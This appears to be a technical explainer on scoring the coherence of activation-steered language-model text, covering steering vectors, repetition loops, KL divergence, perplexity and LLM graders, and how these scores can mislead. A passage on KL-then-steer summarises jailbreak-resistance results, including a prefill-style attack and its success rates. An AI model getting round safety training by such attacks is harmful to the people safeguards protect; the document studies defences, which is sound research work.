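# Evaluating the coherence of steered language-model outputs

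## What steering does to text and what a coherence score must detect

Steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, while leaving its weights unchanged. The best-known public example is Golden Gate Claude, a demo Anthropic ran for 24 hours in May 2024, in which its chatbot brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations on any subject. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the demo with an open model and the Eiffel Tower, and encountered the technique's main side effect. Steering strong enough to noticeably change the output is often close to the strength that makes the text incoherent.

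Strongly steered output can be repetitive, garbled or off topic. Anyone comparing two steering methods, or choosing a setting for one, needs a score for how much steering has degraded the text. Most papers call that score coherence, but they do not all define it the same way.

### How steering works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer of the model (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Louapre used) in turn adds to those numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and repeats the process.

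Many researchers suppose that models encode concepts as directions in this space of numbers. If so, one can find the direction for a concept and push along it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study the commonest recipe, the difference of means. Run a set P of texts that show the concept through the model, and a set N of texts that do not (500 of each, in their experiments). Record the activations h at one chosen layer, average them within each set, and subtract:

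v = (average of h over P) − (average of h over N)

The result v is the steering vector. To steer, add a multiple of it to the activations at that layer during generation:

h' = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for cheerful texts and (1, 1) for neutral ones. Then v = (2, 0). A token with activations (0.5, 2) moves to (3.5, 2) at α = 1.5. At α = 10 it moves to (20.5, 2), where the first number is so large that it overwhelms any information in the second.

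The vector gives only a direction, so somebody has to choose the strength, α, and the right value varies with the prompt. When Louapre asked his steered model "Who are you?", at a strength of 8 the model claimed to be a large metal structure, as intended, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower. Above 20, nearly all the output was gibberish.

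Values of α cannot be compared directly across papers, because the length of v differs. In the experiments below, a strength of 2.5 ruins the output in one paper, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot strengths up to 200. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) makes α easier to interpret by scaling the vector so that α = 1 moves the activations by the average gap between the two sets of examples.

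### The kinds of damage

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes a series of answers to the question "How do I properly recycle household items?" They were generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a system prompt that asks for humour and a "humorous" steering vector. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for humour and once for coherence.

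| Steering strength α | Humour | Coherence | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | Jokes wrapped around usable advice |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Numbered steps that wander off into Bruce Willis films |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Broken asides, ending in runs of "like" and "no" |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Mostly "like" and "totally" |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Little besides "like" |

The bottom rows show the most familiar failure, the repetition loop, in which the model repeats the same words or phrases until it is cut off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer an explanation by proving that as α grows without limit, the model's next-token probabilities stop depending on the preceding text and approach a fixed distribution set by the steering vector alone. In practice a few tokens dominate that distribution, so the model keeps repeating them. At α = 200 with a "joy" vector, the most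 likely next tokens include "happiness", "ecstatic", "joyful" and "laughter", whatever came before.

Garbled words can arise the same way. Some models split words into small pieces, and for those models Taimeskhanov and colleagues find fragments such as "happ" among the dominant tokens. The output might then read "happ joyf happ ness" (an invented example). They also find that a hyphen or a full stop sometimes becomes the most likely token, which produces degenerate text. Izawa and colleagues saw milder surface damage in their low-scoring answers, with whole words in capitals and missing line breaks, mostly when they steered towards passionate, humorous or sycophantic personas.

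In language switching, an English answer changes to another language partway through, as in "Rinse the bottles first, puis déposez-les dans le bac jaune" (also invented). Louapre's vector shows how this could happen. It is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, and it responds clearly to mentions of the Eiffel Tower. Yet the ten tokens whose scores it directly raises most include a Turkish ending, a piece of Thai and a Persian word, along with "lump" and "stalk". This is a plausible route to language switching, but the effects are tiny at ordinary strengths, and the failures Louapre describes are repetition, not language switching.

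Steering can also make a model ignore the prompt while still writing fluent prose. For example, a steered model asked about recycling may write a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower. The extreme case is the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive, where the prompt no longer has any influence, though by then the prose has usually broken down too.

A steered answer may also contradict itself. Izawa and colleagues steered a model towards a defeatist "loser" persona and asked it what to tell a team after a missed deadline. At α = 2.5, the reply says that it was practically impossible for the stars to align against the team, then in the next sentence that the whole thing was destined for disappointment. Each sentence is readable and on topic. The grader gave the answer 95.8 for the persona and 37.1 for coherence.

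How much steering degrades text depends on its direction as well as its strength. Izawa and colleagues found that a model's text broke down at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when they steered it towards an extreme persona than when they steered it back towards neutral behaviour.

### Four questions in one score

Four different things can go right or wrong in these examples:

- Concept expression: does the output show the trait or topic that the steering aimed at?
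- Fluency: are the sentences grammatical, natural and free of repetition?
- Relevance: does the output answer the prompt?
- Overall sense: does it hang together as a whole?

A steered output can have some of these qualities and lack others. The recycling answer at α = 1.5 scores 86.9 for humour but is barely readable. The Eiffel Tower paragraph is fluent but irrelevant. The "loser" reply is readable and relevant but contradicts itself. Louapre's business ideas at strength 8 are fluent, relevant and sensible, but the steering has had no obvious effect.

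Some evaluations keep part of this separation. Louapre followed the AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., 2025) and had a grader score concept expression, instruction following and fluency separately, each as 0, 1 or 2. None of these scores specifically measures self-contradiction.

Some evaluations deliberately combine relevance and coherence in one score. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering with a single vector, began with a separate relevance score but dropped it. At the settings its search selected, relevance and coherence moved together, and the extra grading cost money without changing the ranking of interventions. That is a fair reason to drop the score in that study, but weaker evidence that relevance and coherence are the same thing. The grader was already prompted to judge the coherence of the answer "in the context of the question",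 so some of the correlation is built in. The search also favoured settings with high coherence, where fluent but off-topic text is unlikely to appear.

### One answer under three definitions

Here is a made-up reply to the recycling question: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair, and visitors can ride a lift to the top." The grammar and facts are right, but the reply has nothing to do with recycling. Anyone designing a coherence score has to decide whether such a reply counts as coherent.

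Izawa and colleagues describe coherence as "clarity, absence of hallucinations, and lack of confusion". The reply is clear and invents nothing. Whether it shows confusion is a matter of judgment, because the sentences make sense but a person who talked like this would be confused. Herbster and colleagues describe coherence as linguistic quality, meaning fluency, structure and grammaticality, and the reply deserves a nearly full score on that definition. Robertson and colleagues want a response that is well-formed, grammatical and "on-task", and the reply fails because it is not on-task.

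The descriptions are only half the story, because a grader works from its prompt. The prompts give a different picture.

| Paper | Verdict from the description | What the grading prompt adds | Verdict from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | Arguable | Top marks require that the model "clearly understood the question" | Below 100, by an unclear amount |
| Herbster and colleagues | Pass | Relevance is a criterion; off-topic text belongs in the 1–24 band | Near the bottom |
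| Robertson and colleagues | Fail | The same wording as Izawa and colleagues use | Below 100, by an unclear amount |

The paper with the most forgiving description has the harshest grading instructions for this reply. The two papers that seem to disagree use the same grading prompt, which both took from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). A reader who relied only on the three descriptions would rank the papers' strictness wrongly.

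The shared prompt also contradicts itself. If the reply gave 1921 instead of 1889, it would contain a hallucination and should lose marks by Izawa and colleagues' description. The prompt reserves 100 for answers with no hallucinations, but then adds that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100 if it is coherent. The grader has to resolve this conflict without guidance. The scores are still useful within a paper, where every method is graded with the same prompt. But a coherence score of 85 may describe quite different text in two different papers, so a reported score needs its rubric beside it.

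### KL divergence, perplexity and LLM graders

Evaluators mostly reach for three kinds of instrument, and two of them are formulas.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For steering, the usual pair is the steered model's next-token probabilities P and the unsteered model's probabilities Q after the same text:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all tokens x

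With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible after "Before recycling a bottle, you should". The unsteered model gives "rinse" 0.9 and "visit" 0.1, and the steered model gives each 0.5. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The value is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative. Swapping P and Q changes the value (here to 0.37), so a report should state the direction. Evaluators normally average the value over many positions in many texts.

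Perplexity scores a finished text. A model reads the text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For T tokens y₁ to y_T:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(y_t | earlier tokens) )

If a three-token text receives probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is exp(1.39) = 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means predictable text. The result depends on which model assigns the probabilities. Izawa and colleagues score the steered text with the same model, with steering switched off. Herbster and colleagues do the same but report the average before the exponential, which is called cross-entropy.

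The average surprisal of the steered model's choices under the unsteered model equals the steered model's entropy plus the KL divergence. In the "rinse"/"visit" example, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the KL divergence is 0.51, for a total of 1.20.

An LLM grader is a language model that receives the question, the answer and a rubric, and returns a score. Izawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, Herbster and colleagues used GPT-oss-120B, and Robertson and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B for their main results. A grader can in principle address any of the four questions above, including those no formula covers, if the rubric includes them.

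### Why distance from the unsteered text is not damage

Steering has to change the model's probabilities to have any effect, so a departure from the unsteered model isn't necessarily harmful. The 0.51 nats in the earlier example arose because the steered model gave a probability of 0.5 to a token that the unsteered model gave 0.1. That token could be "visit", which would mean that steering toward an obsession with Paris is working, or it could be a stray piece of Thai that ruins the sentence. The formula gives 0.51 in both cases because it uses only the tokens' probabilities, not their meanings.

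Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", which they measure as cross-entropy on the training data. For small α, cross-entropy rises with the square of α. The proof assumes that the unsteered model reproduces the training data's probabilities exactly. Under that assumption, the rise equals the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions, so any change in the predictions counts as a loss. They found the same U-shaped curve in real models on a million tokens of web text. This is solid evidence that steered models predict ordinary web text less well, but we would expect the same of a model successfully steered to be joyful or evil.

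Louapre tracked how surprising the steered answers were under the unsteered model. He wanted them to be fairly surprising, since the model might have given an unsurprising answer without steering. But very high surprise might mean gibberish. A good value lies somewhere in between, and it can't be found from the surprise measure alone.

An LLM grader can also mistake a trait for steering damage. Robertson and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, through its system prompt and without steering, to adopt various traits, and graded the answers for coherence. "Professional" answers averaged 91.7, "sycophantic" ones 60.2 and "apathetic" ones 45.5. Some of the low scores may be deserved, since an apathetic reply that dismisses the question answers it badly, but none of them reflect steering damage. So if a model steered toward apathy scored 45, the steering might have done no harm beyond making it apathetic.

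One partial remedy is to score steered text with an unsteered model whose system prompt asks for the same trait. Herbster and colleagues do this for honesty and compassion, measuring the cross-entropy of their steered answers under the prompted model. The intended change then raises the cross-entropy less, so more of what remains is likely to be damage. This method works only for traits that a prompt can produce, and it doesn't show whether the remaining difference is a fault or just another way of being honest.

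## KL divergence as a score and how it can be gamed

KL divergence takes little compute because both models only have to process the same text, and it needs no rubric or paid grader. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so even a single position gives an exact value. KL is also differentiable, so a training program can calculate how a small change to the intervention would change it and use it as a penalty.

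Two papers that both report "the KL" may have measured quite different quantities, and every version of the metric gives good scores to some kinds of broken text.

### Choices hidden in "the KL"

Swapping the two models can change the value far more than it did in the earlier "rinse"/"visit" example. Suppose steering gives 1% of the probability to a stray token that the unsteered model gives one chance in a billion, and leaves the other tokens in their old proportions. KL(steered‖unsteered) is then 0.15 nats, while KL(unsteered‖steered) is only 0.01. The second value becomes the larger one when steering nearly removes an option. Now suppose the unsteered model splits evenly between "rinse" and "wash", and the steered model writes "wash" one time in a million. KL(steered‖unsteered) is 0.69 and KL(unsteered‖steered) is 6.2. Someone looking for gibberish should therefore prefer KL(steered‖unsteered),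 and someone worried that steering has narrowed the model's range of outputs should prefer KL(unsteered‖steered). Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, put the steered model first, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) puts the unsteered model first.

Evaluators also choose the text on which to compare the models. Some compare them only at the first token after the prompt. Others use a fixed reference text, such as an answer that the unsteered model wrote. The most demanding option is to compare them on the text that the steered model writes itself.

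Following the steered model's own text gives the KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Write P(y) for the probability that the steered model writes the answer y = y₁ … y_T, and Q(y) for the unsteered model's probability of the same answer. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) = Σ_t ln( P(y_t | y_<t) / Q(y_t | y_<t) )

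Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Now average both sides over answers that the steered model writes. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q) by definition. On the right, for any given opening y_<t, the average over the next token is an ordinary next-token KL. So

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[ KL( P(· | y_<t) ‖ Q(· | y_<t) ) ]

where E is the average over the openings that the steered model produces. This total is the sequence KL.

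The KL can change a good deal depending on which model wrote the text. In the "rinse"/"visit" example, steering raises the probability of "visit" from 0.1 to 0.5, and the KL is 0.51 nats. Suppose the two models agree after "rinse" and differ by 1 nat after "visit". On the steered model's own text, the KL over two tokens is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.01 nats. On text from the unsteered model, which rarely writes "visit", it is 0.51 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.61 nats. Entesari and colleagues report the KL along unsteered answers and warn that it differs from the sequence KL.

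A KL score also depends on whether it is summed or averaged over tokens. Entesari and colleagues sum over all the tokens of an answer and get 47.5 nats for their own method. Their answers had at most 512 tokens, so this is at least 0.09 nats per token. A reader who compared 47.5 with another paper's per-token average would conclude that the method had severely damaged the model. Evaluators can also report either the mean or the worst case over prompts, and can use either neutral prompts or the ones the steering is meant for.

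A few papers compare the steered model with something other than the unsteered model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) convert both the steering vector and the model's activations into token probabilities, and treat a fall in the KL between the two as a sign that steering is working. This KL would probably be very low for text that repeats on-topic words in a loop, because at high strengths the model's predictions approach a distribution set by the vector alone. Jafari and colleagues therefore pair it with entropy, which measures how spread out the predictions are.

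Jafari and colleagues then trained a regression on the KL, the entropy and the steering strength to predict the product of a grader's concept and coherence scores. The regression explained 47% of the variation in one grader's scores and 54% in another's. The outputs were 30 tokens long, came from the single prompt "I think", and covered nine concepts. They did not test KL alone, so how much it contributed to the predictions is unknown.

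### How KL grows with steering strength

When steering is weak, KL grows with the square of the steering strength α, so doubling α roughly quadruples KL. Entesari and colleagues calculate the constant of proportionality for steering applied just before the model's final step. This steering adds a number to each token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The KL is then about half the variance of those additions, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and both the variance and the KL are zero.

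The length of a steering vector is a poor substitute for KL. Entesari and colleagues compared their method with the same kind of search without a penalty, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The unpenalised steering vectors were 1.4 times as long in total, but the KL was 3.4 times as large.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the square law to compare vectors fairly. The square root of KL grows roughly in proportion to strength, so the researchers interpolate between the strengths they tested and read off each vector's effect at one fixed KL, which keeps the comparison from depending on α. The ranking might still depend on the chosen KL, so they also read their curves at values from a quarter to four times that KL. Any comparison of methods at a fixed KL should include this check.

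The square law fails at higher strengths. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, changed which US state a small model, Gemma-2-2B, represented internally. The KL rose roughly in a straight line over their middle range of strengths and levelled off above about 50, so beyond that point it can't distinguish badly broken text from worse text. By a strength of 200, a single token typically dominated the output.

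### Two early uses

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues (2023) steered a model towards truthful answers. They then measured KL to check how far the intervention had moved the model, and reported it beside the truthfulness results.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, trained a model to keep the KL low, using a method they call KL-then-steer. They wanted to make Llama-2-chat-7B more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training), but a steering vector strong enough to help also made the model's ordinary answers worse. So before steering, they fine-tuned the model on 200,000 ordinary chat examples. In seven training steps out of eight, on average, they added a randomly chosen steering vector at a random strength and penalised KL(steered‖original). The model learned to answer ordinary requests much as the original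 would, even with a vector added.

They measured the result with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

| Steering multiplier | Original model | After KL training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At −0.5, the training recovered about four fifths of the quality that steering had cost. At −0.75, where the damage was much greater, it recovered about a quarter. It did not weaken the safety effect at −0.75. On a strong attack that starts the model's answer with harmful text, both steered models gave in 74% of the time, against 92% for the original model without steering. (The 44% fall in jailbreaks in the paper's abstract comes from combining KL-then-steer with a second fine-tuning method.)

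This is good evidence that lowering KL on ordinary prompts can protect ordinary answers. It is weaker evidence about KL as a score. Stickland and colleagues report no KL values, so readers can't check whether the model with the lower KL also wrote better.

### Collapse after the first token

First-token KL is only the first term of the sum. Chat models open many answers with the same few words. If the steered and unsteered models both begin "To recycle household items", the first-token KL is close to zero, even if the steered answer just repeats "like" from the second sentence onwards.

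Birardi and Paulo show a case in which the first token was misleading. They tried to make the model name the capital of Iowa instead of the capital of Utah. The Iowa answer ranked above the Utah answer at the first token, but the model then rambled about Utah and never mentioned Des Moines.

Measuring KL along a fixed text covers more positions, but much of the problem remains. The steered model is given good prose that it did not write, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose that at every token the steered model has a 0.5% chance of starting a loop by producing a token to which the unsteered model assigns a probability of one in a million. The KL on fixed text is then about 0.04 nats per token, which looks harmless, but the model has a 63% chance of falling into a loop within 200 tokens of its own writing.

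The same limitation affects findings about where in an answer the change occurs. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that KL was largest over the first few tokens and then settled, but it measured KL along existing answers, where a loop cannot start.

### Loops that the unsteered model also predicts

Measuring KL on the steered model's own text exposes the start of a loop, but the average begins to hide the loop as it continues. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so after enough repetitions of "like", the unsteered model also predicts "like". Each further repetition then adds almost nothing to the KL, so the average falls.

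Here is an illustration with a 200-token answer. The first 20 tokens, while the loop is forming, have a KL of 2 nats each. The other 180 have 0.025 each. (If the steered model is certain of the next "like", a KL of 0.025 means that the unsteered model gives it about 97.5%.) The average is

(20 × 2 + 180 × 0.025) / 200 = 44.5 / 200 = 0.22 nats per token

A good answer in which steering works as intended might have a mild shift in word choice throughout, with an average KL of 0.3 nats per token. The loop has a lower average KL, so it scores better than this answer.

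Letting the loop run longer improves its score. If the model repeats itself up to a limit of 1,000 tokens, the average KL falls to 0.06. An evaluator who raised the length limit might therefore think the steering had become gentler.

The figures are assumptions, and how soon an unsteered model starts to predict a loop will depend on the model and the phrase. Perplexity is vulnerable to the same mechanism.

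Reporting the highest average KL over any 20 consecutive tokens partly fixes this. The loop then scores 2 nats, and the good answer scores somewhat more than 0.3, depending on how evenly its changes are spread. A good answer can also have a peak, for instance where a recycling guide first mentions the Eiffel Tower, so the evaluator needs to know what peaks are typical in answers that people consider fine.

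### Rare failures

Averages over many outputs have a similar weakness. Suppose a steered model behaves exactly like the unsteered one 99% of the time, and 1% of the time writes one particular 200-token loop. Let the unsteered model give that loop a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. That is a realistic order of magnitude, since the loop in the previous example would have a probability of about e⁻⁴⁴·⁵ if the steered model wrote it with certainty. Then

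KL(P‖Q) = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / e⁻⁵⁰) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44 nats

for the whole sequence, or 0.002 nats per token. The harmless model with a shift of 0.3 nats per token has a sequence KL of 60 nats, about 135 times as much. KL(unsteered‖steered) is even less sensitive here. It comes to 0.01 nats for the whole sequence, because the unsteered model almost never writes the loop.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the sequence KL from a sample. With 100 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no loop.

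Very low values do rule out some damage. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any category of output can differ between the two models by at most √(KL/2). If the sequence KL is 0.02 nats, steering has raised the share of loops by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. Steering that changes the text noticeably probably has a sequence KL well above 2 nats, as in the example at 60 nats. The limit applies to the sequence KL, so someone who has only a per-token average must first multiply it by the length.

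To catch rare failures, an evaluator can score each output and report the highest scores, or the share above a cutoff. This works only if the sample is large enough to contain the failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of outputs, an evaluator needs about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Steering that does nothing

If steering has no effect, the KL is 0, which is the best possible score. A search that minimises KL will therefore tend to select weak or useless interventions.

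Entesari and colleagues, for example, searched for steering vectors that would raise a reward, here a score from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For comparison, they generated 256 unsteered answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

| Method | Reward | KL over the whole answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Entesari and colleagues' method | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Search with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
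| Search with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | not applicable |

The length penalty gives by far the lowest KL but also the lowest reward, below that of sampling without steering. Rewards varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt, and there were only 100 prompts, so the smaller gaps in the reward column are uncertain. Even so, ranking the steering methods by KL would clearly put the method with the lowest reward first.

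Dividing KL by the size of the effect still gives good scores to steering that does little or nothing. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* defines such a ratio, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Lower is better, so steering that does nothing gets a perfect score of 0. Weak steering also scores well because KL shrinks with the square of the strength, while the effect shrinks roughly in proportion to it. Halving a small strength therefore roughly halves the ratio, and reduces it even more once the added constant dominates the denominator.

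An evaluator can make a sound comparison by tuning every steering method to the same concept expression and checking which has the lowest KL, or by fixing the KL and checking which has the strongest effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* takes the second approach.

### Damage on prompts outside the test

Evaluators have good reason to measure KL on neutral prompts, where any change in the output is a side effect. For example, a vector for refusing harmful requests should not change the model's answer to a request for a soup recipe. On harmful requests, the vector is supposed to change the answer, so KL measures the intended change and any damage together.

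Neutral prompts may never elicit the behaviour that has gone wrong. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* acknowledges that its KL budget is measured on the next token of neutral sentences, not on task prompts or generated text. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a side effect can show up only where the affected behaviour could appear. Its test set therefore includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model might start refusing them. KL divergence can be just a few hundredths of a nat on ordinary prompts even when the model asserts falsehoods noticeably more often on questions that the KL check left out.

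KL-then-steer depends on steering causing a small KL on ordinary prompts and a large change on jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues point out that, in theory, training a model to ignore steering vectors should make steering useless everywhere. In practice, steering kept its effect on jailbreaks. They attribute this to training on ordinary questions, which look quite different from jailbreaks.

However, MT-Bench covers only ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure the quality of answers to jailbreaks. The grader for the paper's main jailbreak test checks only for harmful content, and its instructions require it to give nonsensical output the best mark. A steered model that answered every jailbreak with gibberish would do very well on that test. There is no sign that the paper's model did this, but neither the KL loss nor the reported scores would have revealed it.

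### A KL threshold as a veto

A low KL therefore proves little about the text. A very high KL might still serve as a warning, and Birardi and Paulo report some evidence for this. Their prompts have the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They weaken the model's internal features for one state, amplify those for another by a multiplier M, and count a hit if the first token of the new capital appears in the continuation. In 30 observations, they found no hits when KL(unsteered‖steered) at the first generated token was 12 nats or above.

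| | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL below 12 | 7 | 12 |
| KL of 12 or more | 0 | 11 |

As a test for success, "KL below 12" keeps all 7 hits (100% recall), but only 7 of the 19 interventions it keeps are hits (37% precision). Birardi and Paulo conclude that a high KL reliably rules an intervention out, but a low KL does not show whether it works.

The idea is plausible. In this direction, 12 nats means that the tokens the unsteered model would have chosen now have a typical probability of at most e⁻¹², or six in a million. Some of this loss is intended, because steering is supposed to make the old capital disappear. But if nearly everything the model would normally write has become this unlikely, its output is probably incoherent.

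The sample is too small to justify the word "reliable". With no hits in 11 observations above the threshold, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate there runs from 0 to 28%. If KL were unrelated to success, all seven hits would fall among the 19 low-KL observations about 2.5% of the time. That would be fair evidence if Birardi and Paulo had fixed the threshold in advance. But placing a threshold just above the hit with the highest KL guarantees perfect recall on any dataset, and the appendix that introduces the rule reports no test on new cases.

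The 30 observations are also not independent, since they appear to be ten pairs of states at three strengths each. The paper gives a fitted line for each pair, and exactly 11 of the 30 values on those lines are 12 or above, which matches the table. According to the same lines, eight of the 11 come from swaps into Oklahoma, and eight come from the highest strength, M = 20. Elsewhere, Birardi and Paulo report that 37 of 42 failed swaps into Oklahoma succeeded once they lowered M to 5. So the veto may largely reflect M = 20 being too strong for Oklahoma, which an evaluator could learn without computing KL.

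The scoring program also miscounted hits. Three of the 12 misses below the threshold were correct answers that it rejected over spellings such as "St. Paul" for "Saint Paul", and it could have made the same error above the threshold. The fitted line for the swap from Indiana to Minnesota reaches 12.5 nats at M = 20, yet the paper's main text presents an Indiana-to-Minnesota swap at M = 20 as a success, with "St" as the new answer. A single exception would be enough to break the rule, but this may not be one, because the two runs may have amplified different features.

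A continuation counts as a hit if the right word appears, even if the rest is nonsense. The rule has not been shown to predict coherence.

KL divergence is still a sensible way to save computing time when choosing which settings to try next. When the KL reaches 12, Birardi and Paulo use the fitted line to estimate the strength at which it would equal 12, then run the model again at 80% of that strength. The threshold of 12 comes from one model, one direction of KL and short factual prompts. Anyone who wants to use KL to reject incoherent outputs should set a threshold on their own graded outputs and check it on prompts that were not used to set it.

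### What a better KL can fix

| What KL can miss | Version that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse after the first token | Every position of the steered model's own text | Later repetitions can dilute the average |
| Loops that the unsteered model also predicts | Highest average over a short window | Good answers can have peaks too |
| Rare failures | Highest values over many outputs | Failures that never occur in the sample |
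| Steering that does nothing | None | Needs a separate score for concept expression |
| Damage on prompts outside the test | Separate values for neutral and target prompts | On target prompts, intended change also raises KL |

The windowed and worst-case versions of KL are better at detecting problems, but they also produce more false positives. For example, KL may peak as high when steering suddenly and successfully turns the text to the Eiffel Tower as when the text starts to loop.

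A KL score is easier to interpret with a baseline. Herbster and colleagues report the cross-entropy of their steered answers alongside that of answers the prompted model wrote itself, which shows how undamaged text scores. An evaluator could do something similar for KL by asking for the trait in a system prompt and measuring how far that alone moves the model's predictions. If prompting for humour gives a KL of 0.3 nats per token, a steered model that also scores 0.3 is not a concern, but if it scores 3, someone should read its outputs.

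No version of KL can be used to identify a useless intervention or to distinguish intended change from damage. Even if KL had no other faults, it would not be enough to determine which method harms a model least. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on eleven measures of side effects, and their ranking changed from one measure to another.

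## Perplexity, repetition counts and benchmark accuracy

Perplexity is an easy way to score a single answer because it requires only the finished text and one model's probabilities for it, whereas KL divergence requires probabilities from two models. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) call perplexity the de facto standard check on fluency in steering studies, but they found no correlation between perplexity and fluency in their own experiments.

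### Which model computes the perplexity

An evaluator can compute perplexity using the steered model, the unsteered model or an outside model, and the score means something different in each case.

The steered model is a poor choice for scoring its own text. Its average surprisal on that text is its entropy, which is near zero if the model keeps repeating "like". Its perplexity would then be close to 1, the best possible value.

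Izawa and colleagues compute perplexity with the unsteered model. This score combines the steered model's entropy with its KL divergence from the unsteered model, so, like KL divergence, it doesn't distinguish intended change from damage. A fall in entropy can also offset a rise in KL divergence. If steering cuts the entropy from 1.0 to 0.3 nats per token and adds 0.7 nats of KL divergence, the perplexity stays at exp(1.0) ≈ 2.7, even though the model has become more monotonous and has moved a long way from its usual text.

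In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered models with random vectors so that a detector could later tell which model wrote a text. Because the steering was meant to shift the text away from the base model's usual output, they treated perplexity mainly as a measure of that shift and used a different measure for quality.

Perplexity can be compared across several systems if one outside model scores all their texts. Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-13B for this because they did not know how each intervention had changed its own model's probabilities. However, a scorer tends to give low perplexity to text like its own. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 as the scorer and reported a perplexity of 6.7 for text written by GPT-2-large and 18.9 for human-written web text. Part of that gap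 probably exists because GPT-2 and GPT-2-large belong to the same model family.

Perplexity also depends on whether the scoring model is given the prompt. Ardoin and colleagues tested whether perplexity could separate a model's own news summaries from human ones, expecting the model's own to be more predictable. The model's summary had the lower perplexity in 97% to almost 100% of pairs when the scorer was given the prompt, but in only 32% to 52% without it, which is chance or worse. Although this was a test of authorship, the prompt matters for coherence too, because a perplexity computed without it cannot reflect relevance. Even with the prompt, a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower in reply to a recycling question is surprising mostly in its opening words, which make further text about Paris predictable.

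Two details of the arithmetic can change a result:

- Scorers may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If the total surprisal is 120 nats, the perplexity is 3.3 over 100 tokens and 4.5 over 80, so perplexities from different scorers are not comparable.
- Suppose 99 answers have a perplexity of 15 and one has 1,870. The mean of the perplexities is 34. If the evaluator averages the logarithms first and then takes the exponential, the result is 16, and the broken answer has almost vanished.

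### Why repetition loops score well

Loops lower perplexity for the same reason that they dilute an average KL. Take a 200-token answer in which the first 20 tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and the other 180, once the loop has formed, have 0.05 nats each. The average is

(20 × 3 + 180 × 0.05) / 200 = 69 / 200 = 0.345 nats per token

and the perplexity is exp(0.345) = 1.4. A fluent answer at 0.9 nats per token has a perplexity of exp(0.9) = 2.5. The loop has the better score.

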